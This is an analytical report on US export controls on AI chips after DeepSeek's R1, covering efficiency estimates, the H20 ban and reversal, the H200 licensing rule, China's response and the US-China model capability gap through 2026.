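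RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, rejects the claim that the controls backfired. Heim, who also co-wrote the access and performance model, had long favored compute as a point of control. The paper argues that every developer looks for efficiency, including American ones with plenty of chips, which is how companies produce smaller and cheaper versions of their models. It adds that scarcity limits experiments as well as encouraging thrift. If a shortage of chips made developers more inventive, small startups would lead the field, ahead of companies that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that necessity drove some of DeepSeek's work, but doubts that anyone would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing power.

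A formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of how much a shortage could cost. It comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and it makes progress in AI software proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. A company with equally good staff and a tenth of the computing power would then progress at

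$$0.1^{0.45} \approx 0.35$$

or about a third of the leader's speed. The exponents are rough, and a follower can copy published work without repeating the experiments behind it. Still, for the controls to have made DeepSeek more innovative overall, scarcity would have had to make its researchers' ideas good enough to offset a large loss of experiments.

Both sides quote Liang. Asked about plans to raise money in the July 2024 interview, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation treat this as proof that the controls were working. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, though a founder who pays for his company from his own hedge fund might play down the need for money. He also said this before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so while it shows that the ban was a burden,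 it doesn't show that the burden was heavy enough to prevent a strong model. In his next answer he said more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, which is closer to Brookings' view.

Amodei disagreed with Liang about how much the controls burdened DeepSeek. He estimated that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he thought the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. His account rebuts the claim that the controls backfired, but it also implies that they had not yet had much effect, at least on DeepSeek.

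### Chips bought before the bans

Supporters of the controls answered that it was too early to judge them. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls existed, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the controls had taken full effect only then and had "not yet had an opportunity to fully bite." Nvidia had just begun to ship its next generation of chips, Blackwell. The foundation expected the gap in computing power to widen as American companies installed these chips and China's older ones wore out. Amodei also expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers.

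The dates are correct, so V3 was not a test of the October 2023 rules. CSIS accepted that critics had some grounds for calling the controls a failure, but blamed the flawed first version of the rules. DeepSeek's success therefore doesn't show whether controls on chips like the H800 would work.

RAND suggests that DeepSeek would have struggled more if officials had banned the H800 from the start, because it would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. At that ratio, matching the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have taken about 13,700 H20s running for the same 54 days, assuming DeepSeek used them equally well. The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware includes 30,000 H20s. If that estimate is right, an earlier ban would have made V3 more expensive and perhaps delayed it, but DeepSeek could still have trained it.

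Supporters of the controls can also use timing to excuse any disappointing result. RAND blamed stockpiling for another weak spot in the controls, high-bandwidth memory, which lets a chip read a model's weights quickly. Reports of a coming ban appeared in July 2024, but the government didn't impose it until December, so Chinese companies had five months to buy ahead. If officials are always slow and buyers always anticipate them, a fair assessment of the controls has to include the effects of delay.

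The argument could be tested. The Foundation for American Innovation estimated that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, so the effect should have been clear by the end of 2026. The US government complicated the test by tightening the rules in 2025 and then easing them.

Like Amodei, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted the government to ban the H20. Both also wanted it to strengthen BIS. CSIS was more cautious about what controls could achieve. It thought they would succeed only if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia, and that controls could at best slow both.

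### How fast efficiency improves

In early 2025, nobody had a precise figure for the trend these arguments relied on. Later estimates are higher but no more precise.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) | Image classification, 2012 to 2019 | About 1.7-fold |
| RAND | AI algorithms over 12 years | About 2.8-fold |
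| CSIS, citing Epoch AI | Algorithms and model design | 3-fold |
| Amodei | Cost of a given capability, including hardware | About 4-fold |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year, in work that Google DeepMind funded. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

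$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here k is the amount that extra computing power adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in computing power. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same capability with less computing power each year, by a factor of

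$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The three Llama families give very different values of k, so plausible estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The method also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers could not check.

The central estimate supports Amodei on one point, since a faster trend makes V3's low cost less remarkable. It can also be used to convert a lead in computing power into time. A tenfold advantage in chips is expensive to build and defend. If both sides have equally good algorithms, it puts the leader ahead by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units on the capability scale. While both sides keep adding chips, the frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so the estimated lead is around eight months, or six to ten with the lowest and highest values of k. If the follower's supply of chips stopped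 growing, better algorithms alone would bring it to the leader's present level in about 15 months, compared with 20 at Amodei's fourfold rate.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested published methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025 on small models. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose only about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han used much easier benchmarks than Ho and colleagues did, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But if the difference is real, much of the recent progress comes from methods that work only at large scale or from unpublished data and methods. Either would favor companies that already have many chips.

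The strongest later evidence for the critics came from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. At the speed that V3's chips achieved, about 38,000 H800s or H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Amodei had said the controls were never meant to stop quantities in the tens of thousands of chips.

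However, final training runs account for only a small part of a frontier developer's chip use. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million chips for the quarter, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of the total. Anthropic did spend its savings on more computing, as its chief executive had predicted, but it used most of that computing for something other than final runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

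Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a Chinese company from training one very good model, but more likely to limit how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. DeepSeek's position in 2026 fits this. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of an investor meeting, according to which Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger Chinese internet companies received. Liang told the investors that those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." He expected the American hold over hardware to weaken in time, but the United States to keep its lead in capability for now.

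## How American chip controls tightened and then eased, January 2025 to January 2026

RAND, Amodei and the Foundation for American Innovation had all asked the US government to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 to China. The Trump administration banned those sales on April 9, 2025, eleven weeks after R1's release. The ban lasted about three months. By January 2026 the administration was ready to license the H200, a chip with almost seven times the H20's processing power.

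| Date | Change | Direction | Official reason | DeepSeek or Chinese chips cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 and similar chips | Tighter | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | Neither |
| May 13, 2025 | End of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Framework | Looser | "Ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies | Neither |
| May 13, 2025 | Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, smuggling and AI training | Tighter | Stronger controls on AI chips overseas | Chinese chips |
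| July 14, 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Looser | Competition with Huawei; reliance on American technology; a trade deal | Chinese chips |
| August 11, 2025 | Licences in return for 15% of revenue | Looser, at a price | The H20 is "obsolete" and Huawei has a similar chip | Chinese chips |
| December 8, 2025 | Promise to allow the H200 | Looser | National security; competition with Huawei | Chinese chips |
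| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Looser | American leadership in AI | Neither |

Officials gave DeepSeek as the reason for none of these changes. Members of Congress, however, were citing it within days of the market fall.

### Congress after R1

On January 29, 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They asked Waltz to consider controls on the H20 and other inference chips. They also wanted to bar federal agencies from buying AI systems based on Chinese models, keep such systems out of critical infrastructure, and require strict licensing for countries through which chips might reach China. Their example was Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in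 a recent quarter, although Nvidia had said most of those shipments went to users elsewhere.

Some commentators were already treating R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi replied that Liang himself had complained about the chip ban. They also pointed out that DeepSeek had used the H800, which Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits, and concluded that the government should update its limits more often. Their case against the H20 was weaker, because they wrote that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of it, but in its papers DeepSeek reports training only on H800s and A100s.

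Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much broader bill on the same day. It would have banned imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek and the fall in technology shares. According to TechInformed (2025), the bill would have made it illegal for Americans to download R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

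Inside Global Tech (2025) noted that the bill had no cosponsors and no companion in the House. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee.

Most of the experts who advised Congress wanted to keep or extend the chip controls. At a House Science Committee hearing covered in CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that DeepSeek's dependence on American technology gave the United States leverage. Allen said at the same hearing that Washington was suffering all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and getting a fraction of the benefit, because it gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips.

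The House Select Committee on China published an investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on April 16. *DeepSeek Unmasked* alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company, altered answers to fit Communist Party propaganda and had very likely copied American models through distillation. It also reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that American rules "currently" barred from China. The committee recommended wider export controls, better enforcement and, according to CyberScoop, a ban on federal agencies buying or using Chinese models.

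The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), put DeepSeek's total at more than 60,000 chips and suggested that the company might have got them by evading the controls. SemiAnalysis also estimated 60,000, but if its breakdown is right, a Chinese company could have legally bought about 50,000 of them before the US restricted them: the A100s in 2021, the H800s before October 2023, and the H20s until a week before the committee's report came out. Only the 10,000 H100s had never been legal to sell in China.

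### Bans on DeepSeek in government systems

Governments moved faster to restrict DeepSeek's products than to restrict the chips behind them. In early February 2025, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, a ban that TechInformed reported as a response to security risks. Czechia barred it from public administration in July, out of concern that Chinese law could force the company to hand over data. In the United States, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June, which would keep AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

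These measures are weak evidence that governments tighten controls to protect a technological lead. Their main purpose was to protect data, and governments had earlier imposed similar bans on TikTok, which had nothing to do with frontier AI. The measures also did nothing to slow DeepSeek's research. The data risk depends on how people use the model. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, but a company that runs R1's downloaded weights on its own hardware sends nothing. The American proposals went further than the data risk required, because they covered Chinese models wherever they ran. That makes more sense if the worry was also about censorship, hidden flaws or Chinese market share, all of which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had reason to care about.

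### The H20 letter of April 2025

The administration restricted the H20 by writing to Nvidia, without publishing a regulation. On April 9, officials told the company that it needed a licence to send the chip to China, other countries in Country Group D:5 or companies based in any of them, according to its filing to investors (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

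The letter restricted memory speed, which earlier rules had not done. The H20's memory runs at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's, as Heim noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

R1 had made fast memory more valuable, because reasoning models generate so much text before they answer. Developers also train new models on text that reasoning models produce. Heim argued that the H20 had therefore become more important since Nvidia introduced it. This argument and the timing of the Select Committee's request are the best reasons to think that DeepSeek contributed to the April decision.

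But the reason officials gave Nvidia was that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that American rules had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress came closest to connecting the two explanations. On the day Nvidia disclosed the letter, it claimed that the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 was probably large enough to break the supercomputer rule, and that Tencent had probably broken it with H20s. Neither company appears in Nvidia's summary of the letter.

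The idea of banning the H20 was also older than R1. Many officials in the Biden administration had wanted to do it, Heim said, but ran out of time. OPB's *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* (2025) describes the restrictions as long planned. It cites an NPR report that the government had paused them after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a person. The government sent its letter on the day NPR published that report.

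Rhodium Group points out that Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% that same day, April 9. China had just imposed its own export controls on seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the restrictions on Nvidia the first of their kind under the new administration. The trade war, an old proposal and R1 all pointed toward the same decision, so nobody outside the government can say how much R1 contributed to it.

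### The AI Diffusion Framework after May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and had told its staff not to enforce it. American technology companies welcomed the decision. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Altman told Congress "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right approach. He meant spreading American technology to the rest of the world, and added that some guardrails should remain. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, wanted simple rules that would let allies use American products while protecting them.

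The Framework nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. Commerce had published two versions of its announcement. In one it said it had "announced" the rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a new rule. Commerce answered that it had only begun a process and that the Framework remained in the regulations. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued on May 12, that the rescission was unfinished. But it found that a blanket policy of not enforcing the Framework was itself a rule, which Congress had a right to review.

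On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a rule that would rescind parts of the Framework, but it withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the Framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. BIS states there that it never enforced the Framework, so the country caps never limited anyone's purchases and America's first control on model weights was never applied.

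The change made little difference to China, because the older licence requirements and the presumption of denial still applied. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that the administration also issued on May 13. They covered the use of advanced chips to train AI models, ways to stop chips from being diverted, and the risk that companies would break American rules by using advanced Chinese chips. Washington was opening the world market to American chips, but it used the last document to try to keep Huawei's out. Rhodium Group describes that document as treating Huawei's Ascend chips as violations of US export controls.

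### The H20 reversal and the 15% share

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, 2025. On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. AMD received similar assurances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025).

Officials gave several explanations over the next few days. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the sales would deprive Huawei of part of the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and played down the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also told Reuters that the administration had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets," meaning the agreement under which China resumed shipping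 rare earth magnets.

Lutnick's last remark contradicted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had told the Senate after trade talks in London in June that chips would not be exchanged for rare earths. According to Rhodium Group, officials were also now claiming for the first time that they had always intended the April ban as leverage in negotiations. If so, the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers was at most part of the reason for the ban.

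Beijing denied that it had bargained for the H20. China's Ministry of Commerce answered a journalist's question about the American claims on July 18, and *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025) includes the full reply. The ministry said that the United States had in early July lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and that Washington had "now taken the initiative" on the H20. It also complained about the guidance on Huawei's chips.

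Both governments had reasons to be less than candid about whether they traded chips for magnets. Admitting it would mean conceding, for American officials, that China can bargain its way around a security control and, for Chinese officials, that China needs Nvidia. The ministry's statement also doesn't rule out an informal understanding, since it covers only what the London agreement contained and who acted on the H20. The order of events still suggests a connection. During the negotiations, the United States also lifted controls on chip design software that it had imposed in May. The day before the H20 announcement, China's competition authority approved a merger between Synopsys and Ansys, two American companies that make such software. Rhodium Group suspects that this approval was part of a bargain over software exports.

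The government began to review licence applications in late July. In August it said that, in return for licences, Nvidia and AMD would pay it 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. At an August 11 press conference, a recording of which ChinaTalk played, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and Huang had talked him down. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei had a chip that did the same thing. He added that he might also allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with performance cut by 30% to 50%.

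These justifications are hard to reconcile. If Huawei already sells an equivalent chip, Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei but give China little it lacks. But Chinese developers will become dependent on Nvidia only if the H20 offers something they can't get at home. Nvidia's software may be what it offers, because developers who have written programs for it find it hard to switch, even to an equally fast chip, but in that case the H20 isn't really obsolete.

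Bessent called the revenue share a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries. Moolenaar warned against giving the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI, and Krishnamoorthi said the deal made American security principles look negotiable. The political scientist Jennifer Lind thought the arrangement showed that political whim was driving export decisions. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) quotes all three critics.

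The share was not a large sum by federal standards. ChinaTalk's host recalled Huang projecting about $15 billion a year in Chinese sales, of which 15% would be $2.25 billion. It was also legally awkward, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's chief financial officer said on August 27 that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia warned investors that any request for the money could lead to lawsuits. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said that a few Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not shipped any H20s under them.

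### How the H200 rule works

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The regulation, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on January 15. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so officials would weigh the facts of each sale and could still refuse. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

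A chip qualifies for the easier review if its total processing performance, the same score that BIS used in the AI Diffusion Framework, is under 21,000 and its memory runs at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, which scores about 15,800, so it qualifies comfortably. The H20 would score roughly 2,400. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, while Nvidia's more powerful B200 remained barred, according to Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026).

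The exporter must then show that its Chinese sales stay within a volume cap. For each model of chip, the total processing performance it sends to China and Macau can be no more than half of what it has sold to American customers for use in the United States, counting from when the model first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s to American users, it could sell up to 500,000 in China, which would match about 3.3 million H20s in processing power alone. The cap is therefore generous for a chip that has sold well at home.

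The cap also gives Nvidia a reason to sell China the same chips that American customers buy, rather than design separate ones as it did with the A800, H800 and H20 under earlier rules. Because the cap is half of a chip's American sales, a model made only for China would have a cap of zero. BIS further limited this route to chips already on the American market.

To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that filling its Chinese orders will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American customers. BIS explained that it did not want China's computing power to exceed that of the United States. This reasoning is close to that of the freeze's supporters, who see chips as a scarce resource over which the two countries compete.

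BIS requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before export. The laboratory must be based in the United States, have no stake in the sale and be free of Chinese control. It takes a sample from each batch and checks that processing power, memory and interconnect speed do not exceed what the application states. The test is useful because Nvidia can alter a finished chip's performance, as it did with the A800.

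The testing must take place in the United States, and the easier review applies only to chips exported from there, which lets the government collect its 25%. Trump also signed a proclamation that put a 25% duty on advanced chips made abroad and brought through the United States on their way to foreign customers (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. To reach China under the new rule, they must enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia pays the duty when they do. An import duty avoids at least the most obvious objection to a tax on exports.

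Controls on the buyer are harder to check. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe security at the site, and list the customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS says that it will confirm the certifications, but once the chips are in a Chinese data center, American officials have few ways to see how they are used.

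BIS kept the presumption of denial for some transactions. A Chinese company could get a case-by-case review if it applied for H200s for a data center in Shanghai, but BIS would still probably refuse an application for the company's data center in Malaysia. Sales from a third country to China also stayed under the presumption of denial. BIS did not explain why it treated the same company more strictly abroad. The restriction stopped Chinese companies from using the new policy to expand overseas, which fits the administration's wish to keep foreign markets for American suppliers.

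### How China responded

While the US government spent months deciding whether to let China buy Nvidia's chips, the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor," a hidden means of access. A White House official had suggested adding location tracking to chips to catch smugglers, which gave the regulator grounds to ask. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or remote switches and should not have any. In August, Chinese officials warned companies against using the H20 for government-related work, Gordon reports, and an account linked to state television said the chip was not advanced, safe or good for the environment.

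The environmental complaint had a legal basis. Rhodium Group notes that new H20 installations technically did not meet energy efficiency rules that China's economic planning agency had adopted in 2024. Officials had not enforced those rules strictly, so they could still threaten to do so.

The H200 met a similar reception. Four days after Trump's December announcement, Sacks said that China had understood the American strategy and was "rejecting our chips" in favor of its own. Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that he was relying on news reports and was unsure whether the strategy would work. In January, however, Huang said that Nvidia had restarted H200 production because Chinese demand was strong.

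Both men may have been right, because the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies wanted different things. Developers needed good chips immediately, and Caixin reports that they still preferred the H200 for training. An analyst Gordon interviewed doubted that official guidance would stop private companies from buying Nvidia's products. Heim expected the large cloud companies to buy from both Nvidia and Huawei because they couldn't rely on either Washington's or Beijing's policy.

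The Chinese government had an interest in building up domestic suppliers, which had done well during the period without the H20. The chipmaker Cambricon's revenue grew more than 43-fold in the first half of 2025, from a very small base to 2.88 billion yuan (about $413 million). Cambricon remained tiny next to Nvidia, but it made its first profit, and several of its Chinese competitors listed their shares around the end of the year.

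Rhodium Group had warned in July that a sliding scale encourages this behavior. If Washington sells China better chips whenever Chinese chips improve, money spent on Huawei gets China a better Huawei chip and, soon afterwards, a better Nvidia chip. Beijing has no reason to stop supporting domestic chipmakers, and neither do Chinese developers, who remember being cut off from American chips and could be cut off again. Lutnick's talk of addiction made it even easier to argue for self-reliance in Beijing.

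Events in the following months fit that warning fairly well. China responded coolly to the H20, and Washington then offered a much better chip. The cool response may not have produced the better offer, since Nvidia had wanted to sell stronger chips all along. But Chinese officials would have had little reason to regret the policy by January 2026.

### Why the administration changed course

The need for rare earths best explains the timing of the July reversal. China supplies about 90% of the world's rare earths, and its restrictions had disrupted American and European industries. The United States removed several recently imposed export controls around the time China began approving shipments again. The commerce secretary then said publicly that the H20 was part of the deal. Beijing's denial and Bessent's earlier promise count against his claim, but neither provides another reason for the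 administration to have acted in July.

Trade bargaining explains the H200 decision less well, because the administration was offering a chip that China had not obviously asked for and that its officials seemed reluctant to accept. The stated strategy of competing with Huawei is a more plausible explanation. Sacks gave that reason in both July and December, while most of his colleagues were less consistent. He also admitted when events seemed to be going against him, which suggests that he believed the reason he gave.

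Nvidia's lobbying probably influenced the administration's case for easing the controls more than the timing. Rhodium Group observes that Trump's officials largely repeated the company's arguments for selling to China. Huang saw the president four days before the July announcement, and Trump described the 15% deal as a negotiation between two businessmen. But Nvidia had just as much at stake in April, when Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago apparently won him a pause of a few days. His arguments succeeded once the administration also had a trade dispute to settle.

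The policy changes may have had more than one motive. Rhodium Group describes an administration without a coordinated technology policy, in which BIS was drafting new measures to contain Huawei while the White House bargained with existing ones. It distinguishes controls meant to hold back China's chip industry from those Washington uses to win concessions. It expected the administration to keep the first kind, above all the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, because selling Nvidia's chips to beat Huawei makes little sense if Huawei can also buy the machines to make more of its own.

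### Had the models spread, or the chips?

Officials who cited the spread of technology meant Huawei's chips. Trump made this argument most directly, and he was partly right. Gordon notes that Huawei's best chips compared well with the H20 in processing power. But the H20's memory was faster than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.2, and the H20 needed a kind of memory that China could no longer legally import.

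Quantity was a bigger problem for the argument. By Lutnick's own figure, Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while forecasts for H20 sales ran as high as a million. Heim therefore thought that Nvidia would be selling China about five times what Huawei could produce. Some estimates of Huawei's output exceeded 700,000, but Rhodium Group explains that they counted chip components that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Those components aren't evidence of how many chips China could make itself. Under the legal test for foreign availability, the case for the H20 was doubtful and the case for the H200 was weaker still. Huawei's progress between July and December can't explain the decision to offer China a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing power.

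BIS justified the January rule by saying that the sales would support American leadership, and did not make the argument from diffusion. One of the sections it amended already allowed case-by-case review where a foreign product outside American control performs the same function. BIS left that provision unchanged and added a separate one for chips like the H200. In BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology." That is a little closer to an argument from diffusion, but he did not say which changes he meant.

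The officials who relaxed the rules kept talking about Huawei, markets and magnets. They could also have cited DeepSeek's models as a reason for easing, as Brookings had in January 2025. Rhodium Group thinks that R1 deepened existing doubts about the controls, which may have made officials more willing to listen to Nvidia. Four months after R1 appeared, the administration also stopped enforcing its only control on model weights, but there is no sign that it did so because R1 had made the control useless.

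In Congress, DeepSeek remained a reason to restrict chip exports even after the H200 rule. Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department in January 2026 with findings about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek and DeepSeek's links to the Chinese army. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China published, he demanded rigorous enforcement of the ban on military use, even if that meant no H200s reached China.

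## How large the American lead has been since R1

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but they did not do so on broad tests of capability. The best Chinese models were about seven or eight months behind at the end of 2025, which was further behind than R1 had been. Estimates for 2026 mostly run from four to eight months.

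### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from several dozen benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. To measure how far behind a Chinese model is, one finds when American models first reached the same score.

Even if the scores are taken as exact, the date when American models reached R1's level is debatable. R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 that December. The first American model to do at least as well as R1 was therefore o1, which puts R1 one month behind. A straight line between the two OpenAI models reaches R1's score in late October, for a lag of about three months. Counting from o1-mini gives four months. The scores are also uncertain, since Epoch AI's margin of error for R1 runs from 136.9 to 141.2, a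 range equal to nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

R1 was unusually close to the American frontier by any of these measures. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

A gap in months can also shrink while the gap in capability does not, so a follower only a few months behind may still have a much weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so a gap of eight points should equal about seven months. But since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by eight points and only four months on average. (This compares open with closed models, but the strongest open ones were mostly Chinese.) These findings are consistent if the frontier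 has recently risen faster than that yearly rate or in large jumps.

Percentages are harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the smallest on record. On Epoch AI's index, a model 3% below GPT-5 would score 145.5, and the frontier takes nearly four months to rise that much.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

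DeepSeek lost ground in the year after R1. The table gives Epoch AI's scores and its estimates of the computation used in training.

| Model | Developer | Released | Index score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 141.8 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.3 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
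| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 138.5 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 145.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154.0 | Unknown |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 144.6 | Unknown |

V3.2 scored about the same as a Gemini model that Google had released eight months earlier. Alibaba had reached that level in July and Moonshot in November, so DeepSeek was no longer clearly ahead of its Chinese competitors. The three companies' scores are too close to rank with confidence. All three released models that scored around 145 in the second half of 2025, while the best American score rose to 154.

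The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three in these tests, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

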